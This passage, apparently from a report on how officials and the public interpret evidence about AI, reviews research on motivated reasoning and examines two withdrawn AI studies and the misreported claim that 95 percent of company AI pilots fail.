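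Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier independent study that reproduced the original result, six that did not, and three with mixed results. The tally depends partly on what counts as reproducing the result. One of the six was an experiment on immigration policy with 746 Western Europeans, and the paper describing it reports that it did reproduce the effect, though without greater polarisation among the most numerate.

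McKenna and Dunning (2024) found a similar pattern in three studies with 2,799 people, reported in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*. Participants read gun control data correctly more often when the correct reading suited them, whatever their numeracy. This was because they accepted a poor reason that happened to lead to the right answer, not because they found the valid comparison more often. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

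The bias does not always appear, even on divisive subjects. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all four topics.

In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) tested 1,000 American adults and found that the link between numeracy and bias depended on how they grouped participants. Numeracy increased bias when they grouped people by prior views on gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. Yu and Opfer also showed the same data as two horizontal bars of equal length, divided according to the proportions, instead of as a table. Accuracy was 75 percent higher with the bars, and the benefit did not depend on participants' politics.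 Many wrong answers that look political are partly errors of arithmetic, and a better chart prevents some of them.

These studies support the claim that people are modestly biased towards welcome readings of data on some partisan topics. They give little support to the more famous claim that people who are good with numbers are the most biased. A minister's statistical adviser may still misread an unwelcome result, but there is no good reason to expect the adviser to do worse than the minister.

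### Trusting different sources

People can also disagree about the same evidence without wanting any particular answer. Someone who wants an accurate answer may still give a report little weight because they distrust whoever wrote it. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about beliefs on climate change. They argue that most experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning cannot rule out this explanation.

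The argument is easiest to see with odds. Suppose an AI company reports that its new model can prepare a small firm's annual accounts without help. Ana and Ben both start at odds of 1 to 1, meaning that they think the claim is as likely to be true as false. To update, each of them multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

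Ana has found the company's past reports reliable. She puts the chance that it would publish this report at 80 percent if the claim were true and 20 percent if it were false. Her ratio is 4, so her odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. Ben thinks companies announce such things almost regardless of whether they are true, so he puts the two chances at 90 and 60 percent. His ratio is 1.5, so his odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent.

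Ana and Ben now differ by 20 percentage points, although they started with the same estimate, read the same report and had no preferred answer. If they read a second, independent report and each trusted it as much as the first, Ana would move to 94 percent and Ben to 69, widening the gap to 25 points. With enough such reports, both would end up close to certainty.

One way to tell distrust from motivated reasoning is to change the source. If Ben becomes 80 percent confident in the result when an accountancy body he respects reports it too, his doubts were about the company. If he finds a new fault in every source that reaches this conclusion, and none in sources that reach the opposite one, he is probably defending the answer he prefers. The two can overlap, since people may come to distrust a source because they dislike its conclusions.

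Trust explains the gun control results less well, because participants had to say what the numbers in a table showed, and someone who distrusts a study can still read its table. Prior beliefs don't fully explain the bias either. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs about each topic, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Trust and motivated reasoning probably both play a role, with trust mattering most when people decide how much weight to give a finding.

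The reason people doubt a disputed capability finding affects what a government should do about it. An independent test could change the minds of people who doubt the finding because a company published it, but it will do less to persuade those who doubt it because they dislike the conclusion.

### Movement in the same direction

When opposed groups receive the same information, their views usually shift in the same direction. Coppock (2022) bases this conclusion on a series of randomised experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel*, and finds that information rarely if ever pushes people away from the position it supports. This is consistent with Wood and Porter's failure to find the backfire effect.

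An experiment described in Coppock's 2019 draft of the book used a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. It compared people who read the article with people who did not, both among about 1,000 Americans recruited online and in a separate group of policy professionals that included Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. Among the professionals who had not read it, Democrats and Republicans were about 2.5 points apart on a seven-point scale of support for the tax. The article raised support among professionals in both parties by between half a point and one point, and the online group moved by a similar amount.

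Most of the effects Coppock reports are smaller, around 5 percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. His experiments also measure whether people change their views, not whether those views become more accurate. The senator's article persuaded people in both parties even though Coppock describes it as lacking strong evidence for its claims, and an exaggerated headline about AI could do the same.

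Coppock also distinguishes being persuaded by an argument from liking it. People can be angry at an argument, and at the person making it, and still shift slightly towards its conclusion. An official who complains about a report may therefore have been influenced by it more than colleagues realise. But two parties that began far apart on AI could both respond sensibly to a finding and remain far apart, because parallel movement leaves most of the original disagreement in place.

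### Politicians reading tables

Politicians have more practice with policy evidence than most people, and more reasons to defend a position. In *The role of evidence in politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians tables similar to Kahan's, comparing user satisfaction with two providers of a local service, such as schools or road maintenance. When the providers had neutral labels, about three-quarters of the politicians picked the better-rated one. They then labelled one provider public and the other private, a distinction that divides Danish parties. Among politicians with the strongest views on it, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the table supported their view, compared with 38 to 61 percent when it did not.

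Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce this bias, so in another experiment they varied how many sets of results politicians saw. When the private provider had done better, the gap in correct interpretations between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of results to 50 with five. This was mostly because supporters interpreted the results correctly more often, while opponents hardly changed. When the public provider had done better, the increase in the gap was not statistically clear. It is therefore safe to conclude only that extra evidence did not reduce the bias.

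Researchers also tested a popular remedy, making people justify their answers, on 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Participants saw a table showing 83 percent satisfaction with one provider of elder care and about 75 percent with the other. Some were told beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The figures below are the estimated shares of people with the strongest views who answered correctly.

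| Group | Correct when the data were unwelcome | Correct when the data were welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Politicians, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify their answers made politicians more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, though that result could more easily be due to chance. In a companion experiment, politicians spent 21 percent longer looking at the evidence when they had to justify their answer, so laziness does not explain their added bias. The effect came from politicians who had held office for at least five years and did not appear among those elected the year before. When the data were unwelcome, experienced politicians more often based their arguments on considerations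 that were not in the data table, such as fairness or the likely training of staff.

One plausible explanation is that politicians learn on the job to defend their positions, and do so out of habit when asked for reasons. If so, asking a senator at a hearing to explain a view about what AI can do may lead the senator to defend it better without examining the evidence more closely.

The type of accountability may matter. The Danish exercise asked politicians to win an argument, whereas a 2015 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler sent American state legislators letters warning that false statements could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Legislators who received the letters were then less likely to get a negative rating from fact-checkers.

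### Civil servants, development staff and mayors

Unelected officials have fewer public positions to defend than politicians, but they can also engage in motivated reasoning. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and the British government's development department. They found that staff showed confirmation bias, a tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes, in line with their ideology. Discussion with colleagues reduced this bias, which makes group review a more promising remedy for civil servants than written justification has been for politicians.

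Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked policymakers, programme staff and researchers to estimate what a development programme would achieve, then showed them results from evaluations and had them revise their estimates. They worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and recruited many of the participants at the banks' workshops. Policymakers initially expected better results than the other two groups and were more certain, despite being less familiar with the programmes. Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad.

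The participants also paid little attention to confidence intervals. Suppose one uplift study finds that AI speeds up a task by 20 percent, with an interval from 15 to 25, and another also finds 20 percent, but with an interval from –10 to 50. The first deserves much more weight, but they tended to react too strongly to imprecise results and too weakly to precise ones. Canada's advice that evaluators should report a range with every score is still sound, but on this evidence many officials will look only at the number in the middle. It may help to put the uncertainty into a sentence, such as "we cannot tell from this study whether AI helped or slowed people down."

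In an earlier summary of the results, Vivalt reported that no group, including people recruited online for comparison, updated significantly better or worse than another. Officials seem to make much the same mistakes as everyone else, but their mistakes affect more people.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) ran two experiments with the national confederation of municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of impact studies, and they changed their beliefs after seeing them. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

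The Danish politicians often misread unwelcome evidence, while the Brazilian mayors learned from research and acted on it. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and are not a partisan issue, whereas privatising public services has divided Danish politics for decades. The experiments also measured different things. The Danish politicians had to interpret a tricky table, which is harder than accepting a plainly stated result, as the mayors did.

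The second conflict is over precision. Vivalt and Coville's participants largely ignored confidence intervals, but the Brazilian officials valued studies with larger samples more highly. Sample size may be easier to understand, in which case "tested on 12 problems" might make an official more cautious than an interval would.

### Different research for each party

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what people read, but in real policymaking each side chooses its own sources. Furnas and colleagues compared the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides of politics. Only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides, according to Tran and colleagues.

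Some of that separation is unavoidable, because a paper that only one document cites cannot appear on both sides. The data cover policy in general, so the figure for AI could be higher or lower. Still, low overlap limits how far Coppock's findings apply. Two committees that read the same report on AI will probably both move towards its conclusion. But if one reads mainly studies where AI succeeded and the other mainly studies where it failed, both can respond reasonably to what they have read and end up further apart.

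It could also keep a correction from reaching the people who need it. A committee that relied on the original study may not follow the people who found the mistake, while a committee whose sources never mentioned the study does not need the correction.

### Interests in AI findings

Kahan's account implies that capability findings will divide people by party only if they become signs of party loyalty. Whether a model can find contradictory clauses in a lease has no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer. But people who work on AI, invest in it or campaign about it have other loyalties, and they have often taken public positions that they need to defend.

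AI companies gain from impressive results when they seek customers, staff or investment. The same company may prefer modest results when a regulator asks whether its model is dangerous or a court asks whether it has harmed someone. But the company's staff know its systems better than almost anyone outside, so ignoring everything it says would discard good information as well as marketing.

Safety advocates have reason to take alarming results seriously, and some have staked their reputations on forecasts of rapid progress. A test showing a dangerous new ability supports their case for regulation and can help them raise money. Some also campaign about unreliable systems, so evidence of failure is useful to them too.

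Sceptics may have spent years arguing that companies exaggerate what AI can do. When a model fails a test, the result supports their argument and pleases the readers who follow them for it, while if a model suddenly improves, they may have to retract a well-known claim. Their suspicion is often useful, because they are the people most likely to look for flaws in a favourable benchmark result.

Investors who hold shares in AI companies want evidence that spending on AI will pay off, while those betting against the shares want evidence that it won't. Officials have commitments too, particularly if they have banned an AI system or bought an expensive one.

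These interests are a reason to ask whether the person making a claim would accept the same method if it gave the opposite result, but they do not show that the claim is wrong. In the lease example, a sceptic who cited model X's 60 failures should accept the same 100-lease test when model Y passes 90. An enthusiast who dismissed the first test for allowing only one attempt should raise the same objection to the second.

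Superseded findings may be easier to give up than false ones. A politician who told a hearing in March that AI failed most of these tasks can say in October that the systems have changed, without admitting a mistake. The Danish results suggest that experienced politicians will need to be able to change position this way, and a briefing can help by stating that the old result was correct for the model tested at the time.

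## Two withdrawn studies of AI in a laboratory and in classrooms

Two well-known studies reported large benefits from AI. One was a preprint about scientists in a company laboratory, which the author's university disowned in May 2025. The other was a journal article about students using ChatGPT, which the journal retracted in April 2026. People who relied on either study cannot use the excuse that AI has changed since, as a politician who relied on a superseded finding could.

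### A thousand scientists with a new tool

Toner-Rodgers (2024), a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the laboratory study, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He described an unusually large uplift study at an unnamed American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in stages and in random order, so that he could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. Scientists would specify the properties they wanted in a new material, and the tool would suggest recipes for them to assess and test.

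Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39 percent and product innovation by 17 percent. In his data, the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. His explanation was that AI had taken over 57 percent of the work of generating ideas, leaving scientists to judge its suggestions, and that those with poor judgement wasted time testing bad ones. He also reported that 82 percent of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work.

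Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called the work "fantastic", and David Autor, a leading labour economist at MIT, said he was "floored". Both quotations come from a Wall Street Journal article that pictured the student between the two professors. The Atlantic and Nature also covered the study, as did The Decoder, a technology news site that later reported the study's collapse. The paper was cited in testimony to Congress in November 2024, according to the Journal's later account of the affair, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, by Dugan and Lahart.

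Trust in the source explains the professors' enthusiasm better than motivated reasoning does. Each professor praised a result that partly contradicted his own view. Autor thinks AI could narrow income gaps by letting more people do specialists' work, but the student reported that the gains went mostly to people who were already ahead. Acemoglu doubts that AI will do much for productivity, but the student reported a large increase. Dugan and Lahart describe a department that took its students' honesty for granted, and its professors have since discussed checking the raw data behind student papers.

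### From a private email to a public statement

The first serious challenge came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 to question the paper's integrity. He thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company supposedly started using it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret.

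At the end of January, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about a web domain combining its name with the word "research". The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controlled the domain could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning, though nobody has shown publicly that Toner-Rodgers did. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won the domain.

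Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to MIT's discipline committee in February. The committee's review was confidential, and Toner-Rodgers was still presenting the paper at a materials science workshop on 5 March. The public learned of the review on 16 May, when MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that they were speaking out because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI in science, even though no journal had published it.

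MIT did not explain what its committee had found, citing student privacy law, so the public case against the data comes from outsiders. The most detailed version is The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone with a background in materials science. The blogger argues that few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and that fewer still spread them fairly evenly across metals, polymers, biomaterials and other fields. The blogger also could not see why a company would run a large randomised trial on its own staff and then give the data to a single first-year student.

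The results were also suspiciously tidy. Nearly every outcome, including the number, quality and novelty of new materials, moved clearly in the expected direction, whereas real workplace experiments usually produce some mixed results. Even the layoffs Toner-Rodgers reported fitted his account. He wrote that in the last month of his data the company had dismissed 3 percent of its researchers, mostly those with weak judgement.

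An economist could have noticed those problems, but others required knowledge of materials. To measure novelty, Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared the positions of atoms in new and existing crystals, which is hard even for specialists. He put metal alloys and polymers on the same scale without explaining how he made them comparable. The blogger thought the resulting graph looked eerily like one in a paper Toner-Rodgers had cited about new drugs. His measure of quality compared each material's properties with target values, although a company may care more that a material is cheap, durable and easy to make.

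None of these points proves fraud by itself, and the blogger wrote with hindsight. The blogger had seen the press coverage months earlier but found the result unsurprising and did not open the paper.

Dugan and Lahart later found that an April 2024 draft divided the scientists into 421 teams and a September draft into 221. The share of ideas that came from AI also fell between the drafts, from more than three-quarters to 57 percent. A new definition of a team could explain the different team counts, but Corning and 3M both told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with the student. Dugan and Lahart conclude that he appears to have invented the whole study. In messages to other students, he said that the data were real and that he had forged an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Even if that is true, nobody can check the data, so the 44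 percent figure is worthless as evidence.

### How two institutions used the paper

Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official documents that cited the paper, one from the research service of the US Congress and one from the European Central Bank (ECB). They appeared on 27 March and 1 April 2025, after MIT began its confidential review and before it made its public statement. The officials who wrote them could not have known about the review.

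The American document, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), was a short briefing for members of Congress that summarised three studies. In two of them, on software developers and customer service agents, less experienced workers gained most from AI. The third was the laboratory paper, including its 44 percent figure and the layoffs, in which the strongest workers gained most. The briefing attributed this difference to the tools being different and concluded that the findings highlighted "how much is still unknown about which workers will be most affected".

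The Congressional Research Service corrected its briefing quickly. A second version, dated 16 May, the day of MIT's statement, leaves out the laboratory study. A note near the end names the paper and quotes MIT's warning that nobody should rely on its findings. But the March version, which has no such note, is still online in an archive of the service's reports.

In its revision, the service kept the briefing's original conclusion about how much is unknown. The briefing had based that conclusion mainly on a disagreement between the studies, but the two that remain without the laboratory paper agree with each other. The conclusion is still reasonable because there is so little evidence on the question.

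The European document was a speech by the ECB's president, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025). Lagarde told a conference in Frankfurt that early studies had suggested AI would help lower-skilled workers most, but that newer studies of complex work "tell a different story", with high performers gaining disproportionately. Her first example was scientific research, for which the footnote cites Toner-Rodgers. She argued from this that inequality in the labour market was likely to rise even if AI mostly assisted workers instead of replacing them.

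In August 2026 the ECB's online copy of Lagarde's speech still cited the paper in a footnote, with no correction. The Bank for International Settlements, which reprints central bankers' speeches, has the same text with the same citation. A speech is a historical record, so there is a good case for leaving its wording alone, but a dated note beside the footnote would not alter what she said. Without the paper, her argument loses its only example from science, but she also cited studies of entrepreneurs and investors that support it.

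Lagarde used the secondary finding about who gained, which suited her speech about jobs and inequality, and never mentioned the 44 percent figure. A correction that only told people to ignore that figure could easily have missed listeners who remembered the paper for something else.

### Fifty-one classroom studies and one number

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a paper on ChatGPT and learning in Humanities and Social Sciences Communications, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. The paper was a meta-analysis that combined the results of 51 earlier studies, published between November 2022 and February 2025. Wang and Fan reported a large improvement in learning performance, with a pooled effect size of 0.867, and moderate improvements in how students felt about learning (0.456) and in higher-order thinking (0.457).

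An effect size puts results from different tests on a common scale. The version Wang and Fan used, called g, is roughly:

g = (average score with ChatGPT − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread. On an exam where it is 10 points, an effect of 0.867 means that the ChatGPT group scored about 8.7 points higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average student above about 81 percent of the comparison group. Few changes to teaching have effects that large, which is a reason to examine closely how the estimate was produced.

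Researchers pool effects by taking an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. This works well when the studies measure much the same thing, as when ten hospitals test one drug against the same disease. Studies of ChatGPT in education vary far more. Suppose researchers in one experiment grade essays that students wrote with ChatGPT open, and find an effect of 1.5. In another, students revise with ChatGPT for a month and then take an exam without it, and the effect is 0.1. With equal weights the pooled effect is 0.8, which isn't close to either result. A minister who wants to know whether students learn more should look at the 0.1, because the 1.5 mostly reflects ChatGPT's ability to write essays.

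Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping the studies. Wang and Fan did some of this and concluded that ChatGPT worked best in structured settings, such as problem-based learning, and when students used it for four to eight weeks. But grouping studies by length or course type does not separate students who learned something from students who had help during the test.

Another weakness was that most of the studies were small. Within weeks of publication, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out on LinkedIn that fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT in 33 of the 51 studies. With 30 students in each group, the confidence interval around an effect extends about 0.5 in either direction. Pooling studies reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias that arises if researchers publish encouraging results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Tuomi also complained that Wang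 and Fan had not assessed the quality of the studies they included.

Copying errors can distort results even more. Suppose two groups of 25 students differ by 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, which gives an effect of 0.2. Papers often also print the standard error of each average, which here would be 2. Copying that figure in place of the standard deviation would give an effect of 1.0, five times too large. It is not publicly known whether Wang and Fan made this mistake, but in the preprint *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, critics reported numerous errors in the data Wang and Fan had extracted from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting and flaws in the analysis. After two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan settled nothing, the critics asked the journal to consider retraction.

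### Half a million visits and a quiet retraction

By then the paper had received 492,000 visits on the publisher's site, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). It also ranked first for online attention among articles of a similar age in its journal, and Forbes put it on a list of AI research that everyone should read. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that some commentators had called it some of the strongest evidence yet that generative AI could help in classrooms.

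GovTech gives the publisher's count of 270 citations for the study, while Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) puts the number at more than 500. Both can be right, because some databases count only citations in selected journals, while others also include preprints, theses and conference papers. Either total is unusually high for a paper that had been out for little more than a year.

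Wang and Fan had written that "governments could introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education", and encouraged its use in universities and secondary schools. There is no clear evidence that any government acted on this advice, but teachers could act on it without waiting for a government policy. Riedman Report's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* gives the example of a teacher who reads about the benefits of four to eight weeks' use and then has students use AI for every assignment all semester.

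The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. The notice cited unspecified "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to text that NEPC (2026), an American education policy centre, republished from the news site 404 Media. Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal's messages about the retraction. In *Retraction Note*, De Martin (2026) circulated an updated notice on a university mailing list. It credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with raising the concerns first. Readers of either version learn that the editor lost confidence in the analysis, but not whether the true effect is smaller, zero or unknown.

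The retraction notice drew little attention until Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, shared it on Bluesky and LinkedIn, according to *Influential study touting ChatGPT in education retracted over red flags*. American reporters then contacted him, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). The Riedman Report's writer, who follows AI in education closely, missed the retraction for a week. De Martin had also only just noticed it when passing it on.

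Many people also mistakenly thought the paper had appeared in Nature, the journal's far more prestigious sister publication, whose articles are on the same website. The Riedman Report calls it a Nature paper, and GovTech had to correct the same mistake in its story about the retraction. Human Progress, a website about improvements in living conditions, also credited Nature, and in August 2026 it was still presenting the 0.867 figure without mentioning the retraction. Woo and Walsh found that researchers outside a field seem to rely on a journal's reputation when they cite retracted work, and here readers were relying on Nature's reputation.

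### A preprint with no journal to retract it

No journal could retract the laboratory paper because none had published it. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to The Quarterly Journal of Economics, and MIT informed the editors there. The paper was also on arXiv, a preprint repository. MIT understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. When he did not, MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

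Copies elsewhere are harder to correct. In January 2026, RePEc, an index that economists use to find papers, still showed Toner-Rodgers's full abstract, including the 44 percent figure, without a warning. The listing was marked "revised May 2025", which most people would take for an ordinary update.

The publisher of a journal article can attach a notice to the original page, which seems to offer better protection, but only for readers who return to that page. People who saved the file, read a news story or copied the number into a slide have no reason to go back.

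In these two cases, the preprint was corrected faster and more effectively than the journal article. MIT disowned the preprint about six months after it appeared, whereas the journal took nearly a year to retract Wang and Fan's paper. The congressional briefing changed almost immediately. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the original source of a claim, and here the two economists who had helped make the preprint famous told people to stop using it. The disgrace of a star student at a famous university is also more newsworthy than errors in a meta-analysis. Most preprints have no Nobel laureate to disown them, so a flawed one from a less prominent group could circulate for much longer.

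### Better evidence on scientists and students

Johnson and Seifert's experiments suggest that a correction should offer a replacement for the false claim. Neither MIT nor the journal could offer one, and the evidence available in 2026 provides only a partial one.

The two studies left in the congressional briefing are real evidence about who gains from AI at work. In one, customer service agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant handled calls as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. In the other, recent hires gained most from an AI coding tool among Microsoft's software developers. But both studies tested early systems, one of them built on GPT-3, and neither involved scientific research. In some experiments on complex work the strongest workers gained most, and in others the weakest did, so Lagarde's conclusion about inequality may still be right.

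The paper's withdrawal is not evidence that AI does not help scientists, since an unreliable study should not change anyone's estimate in either direction. Even a genuine result would be out of date by now, because the paper described a specialised tool from 2022, and frontier models in 2026 can do research tasks that no system could do then. That does not establish how much they raise the output of an ordinary company laboratory, but a real version of the trial that Toner-Rodgers described would be a good way to find out.

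Other meta-analyses also report learning gains, so the retraction does not reverse the general direction of the published results. *ChatGPT's impact on student learning outcomes* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 35 experiments with 4,193 participants and found an effect size of 0.670, with no significant sign that unpublished failures had distorted it. *Can generative AI really improve language learning?* reports large benefits across 51 studies of foreign language learning.

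But these averages have some of the same weaknesses. The experiments that Wu and colleagues pooled had about 120 participants each on average, and studies of AI in education vary enormously in quality, according to an NEPC commentary on the retraction. A minister could not learn from more such studies whether students know more afterwards if many of them measure work done with AI's help. To find that out, a trial would have to test students without the chatbot some weeks later and give the comparison group the same amount of teaching time. It would also have to name the model, because an average over studies from 2022 to 2025 mostly describes versions of ChatGPT that students no longer use.

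## The claim that 95 percent of company AI pilots fail

The laboratory paper and the ChatGPT meta-analysis both made AI look more useful than their data could show. In August 2025, three months after MIT disowned the laboratory paper, news outlets reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots, meaning trials before wider use, were failing. Their source, another document with MIT's name on it, made AI look nearly useless to business. Nobody has withdrawn the document or shown that its data are false. But the claim is a misreported finding, because the document's figures do not support it, and some of the misreporting began in the document itself.

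### Five firms in a hundred

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on evidence gathered between January and June 2025 from interviews with people from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. It came out of NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The report's second page describes the findings as preliminary.

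The report's main chart separates general chatbots such as ChatGPT from custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job. The table gives the chart's percentages as numbers out of 100 organisations and adds a last column that is not in the chart.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Success among those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
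| Custom tools | 60 | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Of the 100 organisations, 40 never looked into a custom tool, 40 looked into one but never piloted it, and 20 ran a pilot. Five of those 20, or 25 percent, reported success. The failure rate is 95 percent only if one counts the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

But the 25 percent is a share of organisations, and an organisation can run several pilots. If each of the 20 had run four, and five of them had each had one success, only 5 of 80 pilots would have succeeded, or about 6 percent. The headline could therefore be roughly right by accident. The interviewers asked each organisation how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many it had deployed at scale. The answers could show whether the headline is right, but the report does not give them.

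A custom tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had caused "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". A tool that broke even or helped only a little would fail this test, but a remark in an interview was enough evidence to pass it. The appendix gives a second definition, deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets, and adds that the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. Pilots measured that way must have ended by about December 2024, so they used models from 2024 or earlier.

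The numbers are also very small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, about ten organisations piloted a custom tool and two or three succeeded. For three successes out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. That range accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that organisations willing to talk about their AI projects differ from the rest.

### How the report invited the error

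The 95 percent figure came from Challapally and colleagues, not from journalists. They open by stating that 95 percent of organisations "are getting zero return". Two sentences later they write that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", and further on they refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". The three statements describe shares of organisations, pilots and tools respectively. The definition of success also changes, from any return at all to a return in the millions.

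The chart supports none of these versions. An organisation with no custom tool may still gain from ChatGPT, and one whose custom tool fell short of a "marked and sustained" effect may have gained something. The interviewers asked whether organisations had seen a measurable return from any use of generative AI, the subject of the opening sentence, but the report does not give a count of the answers.

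The report also says that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 percent of the time. If those rates are right, 5 percent cannot be the share of pilots that reached production. But a table in the same chapter labels almost identical figures as percentages of all deployments, in which case they are not success rates.

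The best defence of *The GenAI Divide* is that its appendix describes the chart's figures as "directionally accurate", warns that sample sizes and definitions of success varied, and acknowledges that six months may be too short to judge a complex system. Anyone who read the appendix would have known not to rely on the number. Few people had the chance to read it, because at first they generally had to fill in an online form to get the report.

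### Fortune's headline and its copies

The number reached a wide audience on 18 August 2025 through Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune newsletter with the headline claim that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Estrada had interviewed Challapally, the lead author, and quoted the report's "95% failure rate" accurately. But she described the successful 5 percent as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is not the report's definition of success. She also gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, instead of 52 interviews and a survey of 153 people. Nobody has publicly explained the larger numbers, and they were still in Fortune's online copy, without a correction, in June 2026.

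Those wrong numbers help trace who copied whom. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, repeated both, which suggests it relied on Fortune. DIGIT, a Scottish technology site, cited "interviews with 350 employees" and a survey of more than 150 leaders, apparently mixing the two versions. Estrada also wrote that in-house tools succeeded "only one-third as often" as bought ones, but the report's figures show they succeeded half as often. Her colleague Jeremy Kahn repeated that mistake three days later.

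Other copies changed the claim. The magazine of NAFEMS, an engineering association, gave 5 percent as the share of "in-house-developed" tools that reach full use, although the report's figure for in-house tools is 33 percent. The Australian journal Pearls and Irritations, in *What will happen if/when the AI bubble bursts*, printed that 80 percent of organisations had "exploited" ChatGPT and similar tools, where the report has "explored". The 95 percent figure stayed the same throughout, much as numbers tended to in the posts that Hwang and colleagues studied.

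The report's more favourable result never became as famous as the 95 percent figure, although Fortune (2025) ran a story on it the next day. The story covered the "shadow AI economy", the report's term for employees who use personal chatbot accounts at work, often without approval. Workers at more than 90 percent of the companies did this regularly, while only 40 percent of companies had bought a subscription.

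### Did it move the stock market?

Technology shares fell on Tuesday 19 August. Nvidia lost 3.5 percent and Palantir nearly 10 percent, according to *MIT paper states fewer than one-in-ten firms see return on AI investment*, from the trade site Consultancy.uk. In the Telegraph article *The warning signs the AI bubble is about to burst*, Field (2025) described a "shock sell-off" after the MIT report.

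The evidence for a link is mostly timing and commentary. Sam Altman had also just said that investors were overexcited about AI, and Kahn (2025), in Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, attributed the fall to both his remarks and the report. In October, Lichtenberg (2025), in Fortune's *Bank of England on AI mania*, attributed it only to Altman, writing that he had "triggered a tech selloff". Fortune's headline also appeared before American markets opened on Monday, so investors had a full trading day to react before Tuesday's fall.

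Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. He noted that surveys like the consultancy Capgemini's, which found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, had not hurt share prices. The report probably added to the nervousness that week, but no one has separated its effect from the effects of Altman's remarks and already high share prices.

### A minister and a central bank

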